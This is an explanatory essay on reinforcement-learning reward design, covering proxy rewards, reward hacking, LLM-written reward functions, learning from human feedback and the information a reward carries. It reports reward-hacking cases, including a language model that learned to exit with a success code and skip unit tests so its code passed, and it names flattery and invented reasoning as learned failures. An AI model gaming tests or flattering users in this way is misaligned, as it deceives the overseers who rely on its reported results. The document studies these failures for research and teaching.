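A designer cares about what the trained agent does, not about the return it earns. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces this distinction to a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto and states the resulting *reward design problem* as a formula:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

A learning method that trains on a candidate reward $R$ in environment $M$ produces a policy, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$. A separate measure, $F$, scores how well that policy does what the designer wants. The best reward, $R^*$, is the one whose policy scores highest on $F$.

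Using $F$ itself as the reward can fail, as the lock shows. If $F$ is whether the lock opens, a reward for the number of correct choices is highest for the same code, but a learner needs far fewer attempts to find it. $R^*$ therefore depends on the learner, because a better explorer, or one with a larger budget, might do well with a reward that is useless to another.

When $F$ is too sparse, designers train on a *proxy reward*, a substitute that gives more frequent feedback. Additions to the reward that take one mathematical form, called potential-based shaping, are guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but others can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes an example from NetHack, a dungeon game. To win, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents so rarely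 manage this that a reward for winning alone gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game's score, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters instead of advancing.

### A pit worth 5 and a pit worth 20

An agent may do the wrong thing because its reward function is wrong or because it failed to learn from a correct one. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a small teaching program, illustrates the difference. Its agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Two pits, each four steps from the start, also end the episode. Any other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent uses Q-learning, a temporal-difference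 method that estimates the value of each action in each state.

The reward for entering a pit is normally −10, but students can edit it. When they change it to +5, the agent walks into a pit. Jueng repeated the training with ten random seeds, and the agent did this every time, with both +5 and +20. Anyone who watched only the behaviour would conclude that both rewards had the same flaw.

The returns can be worked out by hand. Going to the goal takes seven steps that cost 0.1 each and an eighth that pays 10:

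$$0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) = 6.98 - 0.60 = 6.38$$

Going to a pit that pays $x$ takes three steps that cost 0.1 and a fourth that pays $x$:

$$0.95^3\, x - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) = 0.857x - 0.285$$

| Pit pays | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Best policy | Learned policy, all ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit |

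The two returns are equal when the pit's reward is 7.774. Above that, walking into the pit is the best policy for the reward as written. This is *reward hacking*, in which the agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. At +5, the goal still gives the higher return, but the pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent kept falling in before it could learn that the goal was better. More exploration could fix this. The +20 agent has already found the best policy, so more training would only reinforce it. The two cases are easy to confuse, and Jueng admits to first mistaking the +5 result for reward hacking.

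Jueng could tell them apart because the grid is small enough for a program to compute the best policy exactly. In a larger task, a designer can still score an example of the intended behaviour with the reward that trained the agent. If the example scores higher than the agent, the agent has failed to find behaviour that earns more reward, but if the agent scores higher, the reward is wrong.

CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is an example of the second sort. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players. More training would not have made it race.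 In a set of StarCraft II battles, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, some of which recover over time. The agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and damage them again, rather than destroy the units.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the idea precise. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the reward the designer really wants, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the reward used in training. The proxy is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

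$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

So a proxy is hackable if some change of policy improves it while making the true return worse.

This standard is hard to meet. Suppose the reward for entering the pit is changed from −10 to +5. An agent that stands against a wall forever has a return of −2 under either reward. If it switches to walking into the pit, its return rises to 4.0 under the edited reward but falls to −8.9 under the original. The edited reward is therefore hackable, even though its best policy is still to go to the goal. Jueng reserves the term reward hacking for cases where the unwanted behaviour is optimal, whereas the formal definition also covers the policies a learner passes through before reaching the optimum. Real learners seldom reach the optimum, so a proxy with the right optimum does not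 guarantee good behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the set contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. An expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless the weights for the two rewards point in the same direction, some change in policy increases one return and decreases the other.

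The theorem doesn't determine how large the loss is or whether training will lead to it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, measured both in a small example. A robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt can carry the patches to a bin, one at a time, or cover them with rugs. The true reward counts the patches that reach the bin, while the proxy uses a cheap sensor to count the cells that don't look dirty.

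Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 layouts. The one that always covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and delivered nothing. The one that did the intended task averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches. Their proxy rewards are nearly equal, but covering takes one action and delivery takes many, so a learner is likely to discover covering first. A network trained on the proxy learned to cover dirt, with a proxy reward of 23 and no deliveries.

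Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still on board. The agent trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two patches, again with a proxy reward of 23. Osei proves that in this world the number of penalized events exactly equals the gap between the proxy gain and the true reward. But a designer can write such a penalty only after identifying the exploits. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of its training data came from demonstrations of cleaning without the exploits, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

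Language models hack rewards too. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model that trained on programming tasks. Its reward was *verifiable*, meaning that an automatic check computed it, here by running unit tests on the model's code. The model learned to make the program exit with the code that signals success before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that caused the tests to be skipped. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in what a reward measures, as in CoastRunners, from gaps in the environment that let an agent bypass the task. The early exit is a gap in the environment, and fixing it means repairing the testing program. Agents in StarCraft II found both kinds of problem, breaking the simulator after researchers closed the shield loophole.

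### How practitioners choose the numbers

Most reward designers work by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Booth and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using computer experiments and observing experts at work. Their test world, Hungry-Thirsty, is a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer chooses only four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

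Booth and colleagues found that experts tended to rate each situation by how good it seemed on its own, although the agent maximizes a sum over time. Suppose, for example, that a designer gives a reward of 1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.9 when it is only hungry, and 0 whenever it is thirsty. This ranking is sensible, but the agent does better by staying at the water and never eating. Once it starts eating, it has about ten steps before it gets thirsty, and over those steps it earns only 10 × 0.1 = 1 more than it would have at the water. It then loses at least 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, because the walk back takes at least three thirsty steps.

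The study also found that experts can overfit a reward to the learning algorithm they use. A reward adjusted until one algorithm succeeds may work poorly with another. This follows from the reward design problem, where the learner is part of what the designer is optimizing, but it makes rewards harder to reuse.

Training an agent for every adjustment is also slow. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person ranks some example attempts, the reward ranks the same attempts by their returns, and a formula measures how well the two rankings agree:

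$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ counts the pairs tied only in one ranking, and $Y$ counts those tied only in the other. The result, called the trajectory alignment coefficient, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

One example is a reward for driving that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4, so this reward ranks reckless driving above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs among the four options (a safe trip, reckless driving, staying parked and a crash) and differ on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed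 90 before parking came out ahead, and few people would guess that from the numbers.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners. In each round, a participant saw two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty and a ranking of 12 attempts, and picked the reward that better matched the ranking. With only this information, participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance. Their success rate was 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart as well. They also reported less mental effort with this help. One participant complained that without it, it was "hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

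Two features of the study favored the coefficient. The expert's ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so the coefficient gave participants indirect access to the answer. Participants also only had to choose between finished rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study that was closer to real work. Another 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down on a pad. They could all see 15 judgments that one of the researchers had made about pairs of landings, as well as the return their current weights gave each landing. Only six of them saw the coefficient.

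Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is barely statistically significant. The reported average and standard error for the group of five are possible only if one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four almost never produced a landing on the pad. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so the coefficient improved the results more than it reduced the work.

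### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over the job of repeatedly adjusting a reward function. Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a language model a task description and the simulator's source code. The model writes several reward functions in Python, and the system trains a policy on each. It keeps the reward whose policy succeeds most often, then shows the model how the parts of that reward changed during training and asks for improvements. In one round on a button-pressing task, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reproduces, the model wrote eight rewards. All eight ran without errors, but the resulting policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

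Eureka selects rewards by success rate, so it can't detect a policy that succeeds in the wrong way. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used Eureka to design a reward for a simulated humanoid that should walk up to a package and push it to a target. The trained humanoid threw the package instead. Their own system, RDA, uses a model that can interpret images. RDA splits the instruction into subtasks, reviews videos of the trained policy, scores each subtask and describes what went wrong. In one round, it detected that the humanoid was leaning on the package with its torso, and rewrote the reward so that moving the package gave no reward unless both hands were touching it.

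Lee and colleagues compared the systems on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. They measured success with each benchmark's own test and used another model to rate, from video, how closely each policy followed the instructions.

| Who wrote the reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: follows instructions | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
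| People (dense reward) | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Both systems beat the human-written rewards for these benchmarks. A sparse reward for success alone did far worse on the tabletop tasks, with a success rate of 0.17. Watching the videos had little effect on success but greatly changed how the humanoid behaved. The ratings for following instructions could be too high if both OpenAI models involved overlook the same faults, since RDA improves its rewards with one and the other assigned the ratings.

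Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic checked this kind of result with human raters. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, they rebuilt 14 published methods within one program and compared six of them, including Eureka and RDA, with equal amounts of training. The methods performed about equally well, except REvolve, which was usually ahead. They then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. These were simple measures, such as keeping the best version of a policy from the whole training run instead of the last one, or giving the language model a summary of the feedback. The researchers added a handful of simple choices to RDA to build two methods, which ranked first and second across 21 tasks.

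Two of the researchers then watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each policy had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple arm movements (0.78), but much less for patient-care tasks (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). Of 67 humanoid policies, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a task where a robot should scratch a patient's itch, one high-scoring policy pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

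The problem lay partly in the benchmarks, not only in the language models. The researchers wrote two simple humanoid policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked on the spot, and these scored about as high on the walking and crawling benchmarks as the trained policies did. The benchmark scores, which serve as $F$ in the reward design problem, were themselves hackable proxies written by people, and a more powerful search for rewards would exploit them more thoroughly. The study had only two raters, who agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). That is enough to show that such failures occur, since hopping backwards is clearly not walking, but not to estimate how common they are.

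Some tasks have no simulator for trying out rewards, so a language model must specify the reward without seeing any results. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for diabetes patients and motorway driving. They found that giving the model an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often worked no better than giving it no description. In their alternative, language models choose a few measurable quantities, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. The system then generates pairs of outcomes, asks which is better, and works out each quantity's weight from the answers, which is a simple case of learning a reward from preferences. This method produced rewards closer to the intended ones.

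A person can judge which outcome is better, or another language model can do it by reading a document about the goals. Either way, somebody has to decide how many critically ill patients would justify another month of lockdown, and no simulator contains that information. Someone also has to make sure the judge can see what matters. In the Edinburgh and Anthropic study, a model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the task's outcome, and some of the written task descriptions were wrong. The researchers discovered the camera problem when they watched the videos themselves.

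## Approval and comparisons given by people

People can also train a learner without writing a reward function, by watching it act and pressing a button for "good" or "bad". They don't need to be able to do the task themselves, since someone who can't fly a helicopter can still tell when one is flying badly. But the designer of the training program has to choose how to turn "good" into a number and how to use that number in training.

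Suppose a robot takes a step towards a door and its trainer says "good". The program could treat this as:

- *A reward for the step.* The step earns +1, and the program looks for behaviour with the highest total.
- *A verdict on the action.* The trainer has already considered everything that will follow, so the program should pick the most praised action in each situation and add nothing up.
- *An advantage.* The step was better than what the robot usually does there, so the program should make it more likely. Once the step is a habit, it should earn no more praise.

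Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treated praise as a judgment of the action. Their system, TAMER, learns to predict how much praise each action would get and takes the one with the highest prediction. This removes most of the credit assignment problem, because the trainer has already judged the consequences. TAMER still has to identify which action the trainer meant, since people need at least 0.2 seconds to react. In fast tasks, it spreads the feedback from each button press over the last few actions, according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one.

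Nine people used approval to train TAMER agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 66 lines in the third game. A comparable method that learned from the game's own reward peaked at 50 lines, after 120 games. Methods that searched directly for good policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games.

### The robot that never reaches the door

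Treating praise as an ordinary reward can teach an agent to delay finishing its task. Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for every step towards a door and −0.5 for every step away, and the episode ends when the robot goes through. From one step away, finishing earns 1. Stepping back and then forward again earns 0.5 and leaves the robot where it was, so without discounting it can always earn more by repeating those two steps before it finishes.

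Discounting helps only if it is heavy. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping back and forth forever is worth (−0.5 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.1, which is still more than the 1 the robot gets by finishing. Finishing is better only if the factor is below about 0.82. With a factor of 0, as in TAMER, the robot considers only the immediate reward, so it takes the praised step each time and reaches the door.

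Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call a loop of behavior with a positive total reward a "positive circuit". Such loops are common because people tend to give more praise than criticism. When they asked people to train an agent to cross a small grid whose shortest route took 19 steps, 86.6% of the trainers created one. The agent performed best when it discounted future reward heavily, and its performance fell sharply as the discount factor approached 1.

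An agent that ignores future rewards needs a trainer who judges every kind of step, and it learns a route instead of a goal. Knox and Stone found that an agent could take future rewards into account if it was sent back to the start when it reached the goal and the rewards continued. In the door example, a robot three steps away would then earn 1 per step by finishing repeatedly, compared with 0.25 per step by going back and forth. With this change, agents learned well even at a discount factor of 0.99. They did worse when they mainly updated their estimates for nearby states, as many reinforcement learning methods do.

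### Praise changes as the learner improves

The human feedback used in TAMER would be easiest to learn if people always rated the same action the same way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people do. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain cells, but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it was "bad" (it crossed the forbidden cells), "alright" (it took a detour) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third episode every dog took the detour, and participants rated its first step from −50 to 50.

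| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Sign of the step's advantage | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to praise a step when it followed bad behaviour and criticise the same step otherwise, so feedback depends on what the learner did before. However, it doesn't match the advantage exactly. If it did, a dog that repeated its usual detour would have got a rating near zero, but it got the lowest average rating. Participants may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

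MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an actor-critic method, on the interpretation of human feedback as an advantage. A person replaces the critic, and their feedback takes the place of the advantage in the policy gradient.

Feedback that depends on the learner's current behavior lets a trainer teach in stages. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the learner usually takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of +1 over the usual choice and deserves praise, but once the learner usually takes the best route, that advantage drops to −1 and the middle route deserves criticism. A program designed for one fixed score per action would receive contradictory scores for the middle route.

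In a test on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them but failed on the two that the trainer had built up from simpler behaviours. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the test is weak evidence of how well an ordinary user could train the robot.

The researchers also found a case in which praise made TAMER abandon the correct action. They used many rapid button presses to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and they also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still. They then praised it with a single press, and it drove forward. TAMER adds up rapid presses, so it had learned to predict a large number for staying still. The single press lowered that prediction below the one for driving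 forward. In COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks, with feedback of only −1, 0 or 1. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage. Real trainers can only estimate the advantage, because they must infer the learner's policy from its actions.

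### Fitting a reward to comparisons

If a person's standards rise during training, a "good" from the first hour and one from the last may mean different things. Asking which of two attempts is better avoids part of this problem, because the person judges both at once. The usual way to turn such answers into a reward is the *Bradley–Terry* model, which gives the probability that a person prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 as

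$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two attempts. Equal rewards predict a 50% preference, a difference of 1 predicts 73%, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%.

A *reward model* is a neural network that learns these rewards from people's choices. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce $-\log P$ for the choice the person made. If the model scores attempt 1 higher by 1 and the person prefers attempt 1, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers attempt 2, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap between the scores. Once trained, the model can score new attempts without a person. For a language model, it typically takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which PPO or GRPO then uses as the reward.

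People sometimes press the wrong button or misjudge a pair. If the model scores one attempt 10 points above another and a label contradicts it, the usual loss is about 10, so a few bad labels can strongly affect the model. Muslimani and colleagues, who tested the trajectory alignment coefficient in Lunar Lander, turned a smoothed version of it into a loss that can't exceed 2. They proved that, in the limit as the smoothing approaches zero, random errors don't change the best reward function if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes that some reward the model can represent agrees with all the correct labels. The new loss doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. In three simulated control tasks, it did as well as the usual loss or better.

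### Do people compare results or decisions?

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a number for each attempt, and most work uses the return. Often, though, people see only short segments cut from longer attempts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a segment by how far it departs from the best possible decisions, which they call its *regret*. When chance plays no part,

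$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would get from state $s$.

Suppose a robot five steps from a door gets −1 per step until it arrives. In one segment it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a return of −2, so a model based on returns predicts that 50% of people prefer each one. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0, for the first segment and −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4, for the second. With negative regret in place of return, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 98% of people prefer the first. The same paper describes a car that speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, but most people would probably prefer its driving.

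The return and regret models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. When chance matters, the return model scores buying a winning lottery ticket as good, while the regret model scores it as a bad decision. The regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of segments from a grid-world task. The regret model predicted these choices better than the return model did, and it led to policies that served people's interests better. This supports the regret model for simple tasks whose best moves are easy to see.

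The choice also affects what the program learns. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by returns, the "reward" it learns is an estimate of each action's advantage over the best policy. (COACH uses the advantage over the learner's current policy instead.) In the door example, a step towards the door has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. These numbers identify the best action in every state, and a program that adds them up as rewards still finds the same best policy.

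Comparisons show only differences in value, so adding 1.5 to the value of every step changes no prediction about segments of equal length. But steps towards the door are then worth +1.5 and steps away −0.5, so each pair of steps back and forth earns 1, and a robot that maximizes the total never finishes. Adding a negative constant can instead lead the robot to end the episode when it should keep going.

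In 1,080 training runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared taking the action with the highest learned number to treating the learned numbers as rewards to add up. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. Including some comparisons that continue after the task has ended, where every further step is worth 0, shrinks the unwanted constant but doesn't eliminate it.

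This interpretation also helps explain why developers training chatbots usually treat each response as a complete task and ignore the rest of the conversation. That practice is hard to justify if ratings measure an immediate reward. If they measure regret, choosing the highest-rated response is correct, because the rating already includes how the response affects what comes later. The code is the same either way, but a developer who added up the scores over a conversation could end up rewarding the chatbot for prolonging it.

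### How training amplifies an error

Reward models also make mistakes that no change of constant would fix. They may give credit for a confident tone or a long answer because people often preferred such answers in the training data. To limit the damage, developers usually subtract a penalty when the policy drifts from its starting point, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(z)] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

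Here $z$ is an answer, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and KL is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's answers. At the best policy, shifting probability between answers gains nothing, which means that $r(z) - \lambda \log(\pi(z)/\pi_0(z))$ is the same for all of them. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into true quality $q$ and a spurious feature $s$. With their weights absorbed into $q$ and $s$, the best policy is

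$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q(z) + s(z)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose a language model can give two answers to a question. The plain answer has a true quality of 2 and no spurious appeal. The polished answer contains an error, so its quality is 1, but its style adds 2 in spurious appeal. The reward model scores them 2 and 3 and predicts that 73% of people would choose the polished one. If people judged by quality alone, 73% would choose the plain one. The starting policy gives the polished answer 10% of the time, and training multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$.

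| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Polished answer, flawed reward | Average true quality, flawed reward | Polished answer, accurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1.90 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 1.77 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 1.55 | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.06 | 0.07% |

The reward model's error stays the same size throughout, but when $\lambda$ is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. Training therefore makes the worse answer a near-certain choice, which is reward hacking with a learned reward.

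Testing the reward model on typical answers may not reveal the problem. Gans gives an example with two common answers and a third that appears 2% of the time. Reward and true quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the starting policy's answers, so the reward model looks reliable. But the rare answer has the highest reward and the lowest quality. As the penalty weakens, the policy gives that answer more often, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

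### What penalties and new labels can fix

A stronger penalty limits the damage, as the table shows, and Gans recommends one when the reward may be wrong. But it also limits the benefit when the reward is right, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, not on whether it moves in a good direction. At $\lambda = 1$, an accurate reward leaves the polished answer at 3.9% instead of 0.07%. Training with the flawed reward makes the policy worse than it was before at every value of $\lambda$.

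Gans also suggests leaving the language model unchanged, where practical, and using a separate scorer to choose among several of its answers. Developers can then replace the scorer without retraining the model, but they still need a good one. In the two-answer example, eight samples have a 57% chance of including the polished answer at least once, and the flawed reward model would pick it.

Another approach is to trust the reward less where it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues that limits on how much a policy can change, such as PPO's, don't correct a flawed objective. Singha's method reduces the reward where value estimates or annotators disagree. In simulated tasks with simulated annotators, it cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, so it can miss a bias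 that every annotator shares, such as a preference for a confident tone.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. People then see more of the answers that training has made more common. In the two-answer example, only 18% of random pairs from the starting policy contain both answers. When the polished answer makes up 45% of the policy's answers, about half of pairs contain both. If people notice the polished answer's error, the reward model can learn to score it lower.

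If people don't notice an error, their new labels reinforce it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated rounds of training can lead a policy and its evaluator to settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. It offers this as a hypothesis about failures such as flattery, padded answers and invented reasoning. It adds that replacing people with AI judges passes on the AI judges' own biases. More labels of the same kind can't correct an error that the judges miss, because the reward model already predicts their choices accurately. The judges would need a way to find the error, such as more time, a reference to check against or a test they can run.

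## How much information a reward carries

Opening the same lock took two attempts with one kind of feedback and about a million with another. Information theory can measure this difference in *bits*. A bit is the amount a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The lock's code contains 20 bits, one for each choice between left and right.

Less likely news carries more information. If a learner gives the right answer a probability of $p$ and someone then shows it that answer, it gains $-\log_2 p$ bits. If it hears only whether its own answer was right, and it succeeds with probability $p$, its average gain is the *binary entropy* of $p$:

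$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The formula multiplies the chance of each verdict by the information that verdict carries, and the result never exceeds 1 bit.

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

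A beginner learns almost nothing from being told only whether an attempt succeeded, because it nearly always fails and another failure is no surprise. For a lock with 2^20 equally likely combinations, the first guess yields 0.00002 bits of information on average, while a demonstration of the correct combination yields all 20 bits.

A learner with accurate confidence gains at least as much information, on average, from the answer as from a verdict, since anyone who has the answer can work out the verdict. The last row appears to show a larger gain from verdicts because its 0.15 bits are what the learner gains when the answer is the one it expected. If its 90% confidence is accurate, the answer will be something else one time in ten, which gives it at least 3.32 bits. Its average gain from the answer is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits.

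### The price of a verdict

Attempts also take computation. A language model starts with *pretraining*, in which it predicts each token of existing text and then sees the actual token. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares this with reinforcement learning. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a model that already predicts text well gains only about 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens, or a million on long tasks for agents, before it gets a reward that carries at most 1 bit. Ord estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

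At 3 bits per token, the ratio is 30,000 for attempts of 10,000 tokens and 3 million for attempts of a million tokens. This range is rough because Ord had to guess the length of the longest attempts, which AI companies seldom publish.

The figures are also upper limits, as Ord stresses, and a model may learn much less. Ord checks the pretraining figure by estimating that GPT-4 has room for about 3 bits per token of its training text, if each parameter stores about 30 bits. But *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have room for only 0.2 bits per token, which would shrink Ord's ratios by a factor of 15 but still leave a large gap.

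Anyone who concludes from these numbers that reinforcement learning can teach a model little has to assume that a reward carries only about one bit and that the policy has no other source of information about its task. They also have to assume that a bit from a reward is worth no more than a bit from text, and that a policy needs information from the grader to improve.

### When a reward is worth one bit

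Thinking Machines give a short proof of the one-bit limit for policy gradients. The update from an attempt is $S \cdot A$, where $S$ is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability and $A$ is its advantage. The policy produced the attempt without knowing how the grader would score it, so $S$ contains no new information about the reward function $R$. Only $A$ does, and therefore

$$I(S \cdot A;\, R) \le H(A)$$

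The information that an update contains about the reward function, beyond what earlier training revealed, is at most the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage can take only two values, this limit is 1 bit, even if the update changes billions of parameters.

According to the article, the limit may not apply to other methods. A learner that also predicts what it will observe can gain more from each attempt. For instance, the sound of the lock jamming identifies the first wrong choice, but REINFORCE ignores it because it learns only from the return. The proof also assumes that the attempt itself reveals nothing about the goal, which may not hold for a coding agent that reads test results as it works.

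Graders can also give more than a pass or a fail. A lock that displays the number of correct choices has 21 possible readings, which carry up to 4.4 bits. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written feedback carry up to about 17,600. The figure for written feedback is only the maximum for a text of that length, which random tokens would reach. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very precise score.

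### Thirteen trained numbers

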